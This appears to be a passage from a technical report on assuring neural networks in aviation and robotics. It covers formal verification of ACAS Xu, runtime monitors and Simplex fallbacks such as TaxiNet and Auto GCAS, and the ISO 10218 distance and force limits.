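A counterexample does not always mean the network is wrong. The team decided the 35 networks that broke property 2 behaved acceptably, because they tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, confirming a mismatch between the network and the reference table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

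The running time depends heavily on the size of the region. Around one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the rounding errors small, but acknowledged that these did not guarantee a correct result.

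### Current tools

An annual competition between verification tools now includes the ACAS Xu properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The organisers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, each limited to 116 seconds. Three tools settled every query, including those Reluplex had failed to settle, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

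The best tools use tighter bounds than plain intervals, split the problem where those bounds fail, and use a graphics processor to work on many pieces at once. A deliberately simple entry, which searches briefly for counterexamples and then tries bounds without splitting, settled only half of the ACAS Xu queries.

| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs | Queries | Settled by the best tool |
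|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Classifying small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries on the image generators, even though these networks are up to 5,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network. Only five inputs vary, each over a small range. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. However, the percentages are not directly comparable, because the photograph set excludes images that a basic method could settle.

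Verification tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers after a late programming error spoiled its counterexamples, while the overall winner gave one. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, the organisers usually find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Certification authorities would then no longer have to trust a large and complicated tool.

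Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail on the aircraft's computer, which rounds its results.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All ten ACAS Xu properties concern the advice at a single moment. A network proven never to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead could still advise a left turn one second and a right turn the next, and the pilot's aircraft would carry on almost straight towards the other one. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

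Closed-loop reachability analysis addresses this by following a whole set of situations through time:

1. Start with a range of positions and speeds for both aircraft.
2. Work out every advisory the network could give anywhere in that set.
3. Move the set forward by one time step, with every response the model allows from the pilot and the other aircraft.
4. Repeat until the aircraft have passed each other, and check whether any part of the set enters the near-collision zone.

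Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 to 300 feet above another, the vertical gap is closing at 5 to 15 feet per second, and the aircraft will pass in ten seconds. If nobody acts, they will pass with a gap of 50 to 250 feet, so some of these encounters break the 100-foot limit. Now suppose the network advises a climb in all of these encounters, and the pilot's response stops the gap from closing after five seconds. The aircraft then pass with a gap of 125 to 275 feet, so none of the encounters breaks the limit. If the gap stopped closing only after eight seconds, the smallest gap would be 80 feet and the proof would no longer hold.

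If the network advises a climb in one part of the set and nothing in another, the analysis must follow each part separately. The computed set tends to be larger than the true one, and the excess grows with each step, much as interval bounds loosen with each layer. The larger set can cause false alarms but not missed collisions, provided the real aircraft and pilots stay within the model's limits.

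*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) credits Julian and Kochenderfer with early proofs of this kind for two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. It also cites a 2023 comparison of methods for collision avoidance, in which no tool could both settle every query in principle and handle large problems.

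A safety certificate can help prove that a system stays safe without following the encounter step by step. The certificate is a second network that marks some states as safe. A tool must then prove that no marked state breaks the safety limit and that every marked state leads to another marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. The 2026 competition included 12 such queries for standard control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled them all, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the proofs depend on accurate equations of motion.

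### Safety Nets

Proving ten properties leaves most of a network's advice unchecked. A Safety Net checks all of it against the reference table and corrects every mistake:

1. List every combination of input values in the table. These combinations form a grid.
2. Train a network to reproduce the table's advisories.
3. Run the network at every grid point and compare its answer with the table.
4. Store each point where they disagree, together with the correct advisory.
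5. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point and look it up in the store. If it is there, give the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network.

The developers don't need separate test data because the network is meant to memorise a finite table. Even a poor network is acceptable, but it needs a larger store.

Christensen and colleagues at DLR published a study in August 2026 that looks for the smallest combination of network and store. They varied the number and size of the layers, the type of unit and the form of the output, and trained each version five times. Networks with 3 to 5 hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best and reproduced at least 97% of the entries on average. The table gives the results for the final systems (one MiB is slightly more than a megabyte).

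| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On an ordinary processor in a workstation, an answer took less than 50 millionths of a second, while the system needs one per second.

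The study reports that the Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller than a 4,096 MiB table for ACAS Xu. But ACAS Xu covers far more situations than these two simplified systems. HorizontalCAS, for instance, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. At one byte per grid point, a plain list of the correct advisories would take up only about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues expect more compact storage to bring VerticalCAS down to about 20 MiB, and say that a full-scale version would be considerably larger than their figures. The study therefore shows that the method gives correct answers on the grid, but not yet that it saves memory. The decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built from ACAS Xu tables are also exact, and they don't need a network.

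### Between the grid points

The DLR guarantee holds only at the grid points. HorizontalCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees, so the system may treat an aircraft 4.5 degrees to the right as if it were straight ahead. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that is an error of about 3,100 feet. The advice will match the table's entry for the rounded position, but it may not be the best for the real one. The original table-based systems interpolate by blending the scores of neighbouring entries, so they may give different advice in the same situation.

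An earlier Safety Net, presented by Damour and colleagues in 2021, covers the space between table entries. According to Christensen and colleagues, that team divided part of the horizontal ACAS Xu table into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes with table entries at their edges. The team first used a fast bounding tool to try to prove that every advisory the network could give inside a box was consistent with the table. They then ran Reluplex and another exact solver on the undecided boxes. The store took over any box still without a proof.

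This rules out a strange answer between two grid points, but it does not determine exactly where the advice should change inside a box whose edges have different advisories. The proof also covered only one pair of aircraft speeds, and only situations with no time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, whereas the DLR check included every time value in its grid.

Both versions treat the table as correct. Adaptive stress testing found near mid-air collisions in an ACAS X system that used tables, so a perfect Safety Net for those tables would give the same dangerous advice.

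### Networks without a reference table

A runway detector has no reference table, so it can't have a Safety Net of this kind. Checking every possible image would also be impossible, since even a 10-by-10-pixel image in pure black and white has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions.

Engineers can sometimes specify part of what a network should do. For the network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, they can require the estimate to move in the expected direction when certain readings change, or to stay within a set range under given conditions. Several tools settled all 62 queries about this network, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. Most of these properties apply only near one recorded set of readings, so proving them does not show that the estimates are accurate.

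For camera images, the property to be proved is usually that small changes to a single picture do not change the network's answer. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes and are trained to make such proofs easier. For changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps in each pixel, one network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and a tool could prove the result stable for 66.0%. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified only 57.2% correctly, and the result could be proved stable for 35.5%. The runway camera described earlier takes images 4,000 pixels wide, and rain or a low sun changes them in ways that a small limit on each pixel does not cover.

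Proofs about camera movement are just as narrow. In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The tests that disrupted vision-language-action models moved the camera by up to 5 centimetres, 5,000 times as far.

Engineers can work around the lack of a specification by replacing the camera with a second network that generates images. For an aircraft on a taxiway, this network turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into an image for the steering network. The verification tool treats the two networks as one, so it has to cover only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. It tries to prove that the steering command stays close to the one a simple formula would give. A proof would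 cover every image the generator can produce, but not a real puddle or shadow that it never produces.

Robot policies are even harder to prove safe. A vision-language-action model with seven billion weights is about 50 times larger than the largest network whose size Ladner and colleagues list. Engineers would also have to define "Put the bracket in the left tray" mathematically for every camera image, and a closed-loop proof would need equations for how the bracket slides, tips and catches on the gripper. They might prove that a small change in brightness barely alters one movement command, but this would not show that the movement was safe.

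## Runtime monitors and fallback systems in aircraft

Engineers can't yet prove that a camera-based network will always give a safe answer, but they can let it control the aircraft only while a simpler system, called a runtime monitor, checks the network or its inputs. If the monitor finds a problem, a fallback system takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. It has four parts:

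- A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally steers the aircraft. Engineers have not fully verified it.
- A monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to break a safety limit.
- A fallback controller always has a safe command ready. It may perform less well, but engineers can verify it by ordinary methods.
- A switch passes on the complex controller's command until the monitor predicts a violation, then passes on the fallback's.

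*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor does not depend on how the complex controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller, even with a monitor.

The complex controller can also be a person. The F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out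 that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so its record supports the switching design but provides little evidence of how well a monitor can check a neural network.

### When to switch

An aircraft can be within every limit and still be past the point of recovery. Suppose it is descending at v metres per second, the switch and fallback take t seconds to act, and the fallback can then slow the descent by a metres per second every second. The height it needs is:

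h = vt + v² / 2a

An aircraft descending at 20 metres per second, with a one-second delay before it starts to recover and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, needs 20 + 40 = 60 metres to stop its descent. At 50 metres, it can no longer avoid the ground. If the monitor checks once a second, it has to switch to the fallback controller at any height below 80 metres, because the aircraft may drop another 20 metres before the next check. An altimeter that can read 10 metres too high raises the threshold to 90 metres. The complex controller might also steepen the descent between checks, which requires a further margin.

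Some monitors compare the aircraft's state with a boundary that engineers calculated beforehand. Others simulate the fallback manoeuvre during flight and switch to it when it would only just succeed. Simulation works better for complicated aircraft and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

The fallback must also leave the aircraft in a safe state. A taxiing aircraft can stop. For an aircraft in flight, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle clear of obstacles. At 70 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the circle is about 1.7 kilometres across, and the aircraft can stay in it only while it has fuel.

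Engineers must also decide when to return control to the complex controller. If the switch does this as soon as the danger passes, the network may cause the same danger again, and control can alternate rapidly between the network and the fallback. Auto GCAS therefore holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International set out this kind of design in standard practice F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) lists the 2021 edition with a title that refers to aircraft systems in general.

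*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, summarises the principle. Engineers treat the AI's output as "unassured" even when its inputs are reliable. The monitor is conventional software that they certify separately, and the fallback may restrict what the aircraft can do.

F3269 allows several fallbacks side by side, for instance one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of a no-fly zone. Two of them may require different manoeuvres at the same time. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that satisfies all the limits, but it costs more to develop. Separate modules are easier to verify and can deal with the most urgent danger first, although the aircraft may then enter the no-fly zone while it avoids the ground.

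The 2021 edition also allows for safety filters, which change the controller's command as little as necessary instead of replacing it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a filter on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

Cofer (2020) writes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that one aim of the standard is for the FAA to let manufacturers update the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for height above the ground, but it is much harder for a runway detector, because a program that checks whether the network has found the runway may have to find the runway itself.

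### The TaxiNet experiments

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. It has 24 layers and uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. A simple formula turns these two estimates into a steering command, and the next image shows the result. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

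Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace added four monitors:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings to track the distance from the centreline.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the line in the image with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings and takes over if the other two are unavailable.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal taxiing.

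A selector uses the position estimate with the smallest expected error. Another program then sets the aircraft to normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on its position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids needless stops on a runway, where another aircraft may be about to land. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

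The team deliberately used badly trained networks to create a disturbance. At four in the afternoon they ran a network trained only on morning images, and at noon they ran one trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's results are demonstrations and do not include detection or false-alarm rates.

The monitors are also not fully independent, because the computer-vision estimate resets the GPS position and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the vision program mistakes another painted line for the centreline, the error can spread to all three. But without resets, a velocity error of 5 centimetres per second would use up the whole 1.5-metre allowance in 30 seconds.

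Later studies tried other disturbances. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline. Without a monitor, TaxiNet had less than a 90% probability of getting within 1 metre of the line over the next 100 metres.

He and Schumann simulated dirt on the lens of a similar system. One network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while another was less accurate but tolerated dirt better. Their monitor can therefore switch between networks before it uses the fallback. To prevent rapid switching, an example rule requires poor image quality to last ten seconds before the monitor switches. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second, the usual speed in TaxiNet tests, would cover 50 metres in that time.

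Collins applied the same design to collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a monitor that predicts the paths of both aircraft and compares the network's plan with one from a conventional backup planner. The tests included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm.

### What each kind of monitor misses

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor measures conditions such as altitude, light and visibility and raises an alarm when one leaves its permitted range. European guidance requires this monitoring, according to Torens and Gupta. But a network can fail inside the ODD. In one simulated morning run, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered off the runway. At night, from the same position, it did not detect the marking and taxied correctly. A monitor that restricted TaxiNet to clear daylight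 would have raised an alarm only during the night run.

The limits of an operational design domain (ODD) may also depend on each other. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines measured light, fog, rain and speed into one confidence score for a self-parking car. This avoids treating each condition separately, but the score covers only those conditions.

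Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input is from the training data. Cima and colleagues call it a prerequisite for any performance guarantee, because such guarantees hold only for inputs like those used in development. It does not catch the network's errors on familiar images, and it can reject unfamiliar images that the network handles well.

Another possible signal is the network's own uncertainty. One common method trains several networks with different starting weights and raises an alarm when their answers differ. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used this method with five versions of TaxiNet. All five confidently gave similar wrong answers in some positions, and they disagreed in others where the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. As *GURU* notes, uncertainty estimates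 also get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when pilots most need them.

Comparing the camera network's output with an independent sensor such as GPS can reveal errors even when the network reports high confidence, just as a second altimeter can reveal a bias in the first. The comparison misses errors smaller than the alarm threshold and errors that both sources share, such as a wrong runway position in a database that the designers used for both.

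A monitor that checks the aircraft's predicted path can work without identifying why the network failed, and it ignores harmless errors. Chakraborty and colleagues found positions where TaxiNet made large errors but the aircraft recovered, and others where small errors led it off the runway. But a path monitor needs the aircraft's true position. If it takes the position from the network it is checking, then when the network is wrong, it will predict a safe path from the wrong position.

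### Detection rates and false alarms

Chakraborty and colleagues built a detector for TaxiNet that learns which images lead the aircraft off the runway. They first calculated which starting positions led to failure within ten seconds, then used the results to label 240,000 simulated images for training. They tested the detector on 120,000 evening images, although the training images showed only mornings and nights. They tried an ordinary alarm threshold and a stricter one, set to catch 99.5% of failures. The table gives the results for clear weather.

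| Airport | Failures caught, ordinary | All images judged correctly, ordinary | Failures caught, strict | All images judged correctly, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson, Alaska | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark (not in training) | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco (not in training) | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

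At Newark, the strict detector missed 1.9% of failures, nearly four times the intended 0.5%. The 0.5% guarantee assumes that images come from the same conditions as the calibration set, which included no evening images and none from Newark. At San Francisco, the detector misjudged 27.7% of images, and almost all of these errors were false alarms. The system processes 25 images a second, so that would mean about seven false alarms a second. However, the test images came from randomly chosen positions, so the rate in normal taxiing could be very different.

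The detector also missed failures caused by yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. It is a neural network that uses the same camera as TaxiNet, so it isn't the simple, verified monitor that the Simplex architecture requires.

The fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for every image that raised an alarm. The share of starting situations that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a reduction of only about 42%, even though the detection rate was 98 or 99%. At 25 images a second, this braking would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop the aircraft, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

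False alarms are also a hazard. Suppose an AI fails once in 10,000 hours and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. Pilots will then get about 100 false alarms for every real one, and may start to ignore alarms. If each alarm triggers a handover, and one handover in 10,000 causes an accident, the false alarms alone will cause 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, ten times the limit for hazardous failures.

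The developers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The developers concluded from this that the system should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, after an alert pilot would already have reacted. In the 2016 dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet.

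### The combined failure rate

Suppose an AI fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses have nothing to do with the cause of the failure, the rate of undetected failures is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This just meets aviation's limit for hazardous failures. But now suppose that a tenth of the AI's failures come from a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as dirt on a shared lens. If β is the share of failures with such a common cause and m is the monitor's miss rate for the rest, the combined rate is:

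10⁻⁴ × [β + (1 − β)m] = 10⁻⁴ × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001] ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

The result is a hundred times worse, and a better monitor barely improves it:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

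These figures also assume that the fallback always works. If it fails once in 1,000 activations, it adds nearly another 10⁻⁷ per hour.

To be 95% confident that β, the share of AI failures whose cause also makes the monitor fail, is below 0.1%, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 independent AI failures, none with such a common cause. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of operation. In practice, they have to look for parts that the AI and monitor share, such as the camera, power supply, computer, map and training data, and inject faults into each one to see whether both fail together.

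*GURU* reports that the established defence against common-cause software faults in nuclear plants is to use different designs. This reduces β but may not bring it to zero, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 program versions showed. A GPS monitor is a better check on a camera network than a second camera network, as long as the monitor is never reset using data from the camera.

### Handing over to the pilot

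In many designs, the pilot is the fallback. This works only if the pilot has enough time to act and enough information to know what to do.

On a typical approach at 70 metres per second, an aircraft descends about 12 feet per second. If the runway detector fails at 200 feet and the pilot responds in 5 seconds, as the simulated pilots did in the ACAS X tests, the aircraft is at 140 feet and can probably still climb away. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to understand the problem, the aircraft is at 20 feet. On the ground there may be even less time. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second, 5 metres from the centreline and heading 10 degrees away from it. If the runway edge is 10 metres from the centreline, the aircraft reaches it in under six seconds.

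The alarm also has to identify what has failed and what still works. "Camera position unreliable, GPS available" is more useful than a general warning tone. In fog, a pilot who loses the detector's picture of the runway and has no other guidance can't take over the landing and has to abandon it. In the 2016 F-16 dive, the "altitude" and "pull up" warnings had already sounded in the cockpit, but the pilot was unconscious, so only an automatic fallback could help.

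Taking over from an AI can be much easier for pilots in a test flight than in ordinary service. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes plans for a neural network to fly one aircraft in formation with another. If anything unforeseen happens, the pilots of both aircraft take control and end the test. They know every scenario in advance, and a minimum altitude keeps them clear of the ground. An airline crew several hours into a routine flight would have neither advantage if the AI failed on approach.

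## Protecting people around robots controlled by AI

Most factory robots can simply stop if their AI fails, so engineers use a form of the Simplex architecture whose fallback is to stop the robot. The AI chooses the robot's movements, while separate safety-rated hardware and software limit the robot's speed, force and workspace, or stop it.

A typical stop function has three parts. A sensor detects a person, for example when someone breaks the beams of a light curtain across an opening. A safety controller decides whether to stop the robot. Two contactors (heavy electrical switches) then cut the power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm still. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, quote the dangerous failure rates of a Siemens example that starts with an emergency stop button:

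button + controller + contactors = 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

This is better than PL e requires, and none of the three figures depends on the AI. Engineers assume the AI may command any movement the arm can make, and they design the protection for the worst one. They can then retrain the model without reassessing the stop function, as long as the robot's top speed, reach, tools and workpieces stay within the original limits.

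### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a working installation. The 2011 edition generally required safety functions to meet performance level (PL) d and category 3. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the function, which usually requires two parallel channels.

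The 2025 edition largely replaces this blanket requirement with a level for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these examples from Part 2:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when someone presses a button | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a gate or sensor guards | PL d |
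| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when a worker does not hold the enabling switch correctly | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

The emergency stop has a lower level, probably because it only supplements the automatic protection. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button.

Designers may depart from a default level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. Experts disagree about how binding the list is. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mandatory annex with minimum levels, whereas IBF Solutions calls it informative. PL d with category 3 remains one of three ways to meet the new minimum, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. The other two use SIL 2, a comparable grade from the related standard IEC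 62061, and one of them requires a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has an arm of no more than 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only PL b. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, as most industrial robots are, and its safety functions need PL d.

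Nelson Shea, who has chaired the ISO working group on robot safety, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the new edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few. They include checking that a stopped robot stays still, limiting a robot's stopping time and distance, and keeping the arm inside boundaries set in software. Hartmann and colleagues add that the software must generate a checksum, a number calculated from all the safety settings, so that an inspector can see whether someone has changed one.

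The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". A robot may be harmless with a soft gripper but dangerous with a blade, so under Part 2 the safety assessment covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task program. A vision-language-action model has no fixed task program to assess, so the integrator has to set limits on the tasks and objects instead, much like an operational design domain.

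### Keeping people at a safe distance

A robot installation does not need a fence if other protection works. One option is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Part 2 contains the formula for the smallest permitted distance, which comes from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

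Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, so it stops after another 0.4 seconds. If nobody measures how fast the worker is walking, the calculation uses 1.6 metres per second. The last three values below depend on the equipment, and those for C and Z_d are invented for the example.

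| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's stopping distance | 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | – | 0.15 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | – | 0.05 m |
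| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | – | under 0.001 m |
| S | Total | | 1.30 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the required distance. Slowing the robot to 0.5 metres per second shortens that distance to 0.78 metres, mainly because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops. Such systems therefore usually slow the robot in stages as somebody approaches.

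Detection delay is expensive because both the person and the robot keep moving during it. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* multiplies the sensor's delay by the sum of the two speeds. If detection takes 0.2 seconds longer, the extra distance is:

(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.52 metres

The worker in the example would then have to stay 1.82 metres away.

Researchers have published much shorter distances, but some depend on optimistic assumptions. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for an arm with a top speed of 5 metres per second, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. An arm that brakes steadily from 5 metres per second would travel 25 centimetres in those 0.1 seconds, which raises the result to about 0.44 metres.

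AI control affects two of the inputs used to calculate a safe distance between people and a robot, which are the robot's speed and its reach. A conventional program moves the arm at a known speed at each point of its path, so an engineer can calculate the distance for each point. With a vision-language-action model, the engineer should use the highest speed that the safety function allows. The robot's reach can also change with what it picks up. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any attached parts in the space that the robot may sweep through while it stops. If a model grips a 40-centimetre bar by one end, the bar may extend the arm's reach by nearly 40 centimetres.

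### Limits on contact

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough to prevent injury. Part 2 gives limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes a blow, after which the body part can move away, from clamping, such as when the robot's arm traps a hand against a table.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how engineers convert the force limit for a blow into a speed limit. They treat the body region as a spring and limit the energy that the robot can transfer to it:

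v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

The robot's speed limit is v = F/√(μk), where F is the largest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h) combines the effective masses of the robot (m_r) and the body region (m_h). Suppose a worker's chest has a force limit of 250 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms and the speed limit is 0.56 metres per second. If the robot picks up a casting that raises its effective mass to 20 kilograms, the limit drops to 0.43 metres per second. For a hand, which weighs well under a kilogram, the same casting would lower the limit by less than 2%.

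A force within its limit can still cause an injury if it acts on a small area, because pressure is force divided by area. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 20 square centimetres of padding, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre when applied through a tenth of a square centimetre of bracket edge. IBF Solutions therefore considers pressure limits most relevant to sharp workpieces and tools, and force limits most relevant to broad surfaces such as the robot's arm.

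Integrators can round off the gripper's edges and cover it with soft material, but they usually can't pad the workpiece. A vision-language-action model may also pick up a bracket with its sharp edge facing outwards, or a screwdriver that somebody left in the bin. Force sensors in the joints respond only after contact, and they measure force rather than pressure. The integrator therefore has to assume the robot will be holding the sharpest object within its reach, or keep such objects out of reach. The new edition requires a separate risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

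A force limit outside the network also covers failures that the network cannot detect. In the frozen-camera tests by Suh and colleagues, for example, such a limit would have reduced the excessive force without detecting that the image was frozen.

### Testing the protection on site

The calculations use data about the robot, but the finished installation may behave differently. For example, a heavy gripper and worn brakes both lengthen the stopping distance. Part 1 calls for stopping data at 33, 66 and 100% of the maximum speed, load and extension, unless the robot has built-in functions that limit its stopping time or distance.

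On site, integrators run the robot at its highest permitted speed with its heaviest load, trigger a stop, and measure its stopping time and distance. If the arm in the earlier example takes 0.5 seconds to brake instead of 0.4, the required distance rises from 1.30 to 1.51 metres. The integrator then has to move the detection boundary back by 21 centimetres or slow the robot down.

For applications that permit contact, the new edition requires measurements of force and pressure. The integrator places an instrument where the robot could hit or trap somebody. The instrument's spring and layer of damping material imitate the stiffness of the body part at risk. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators choose the measuring points from experience, and they suggest using simulation to find the worst ones.

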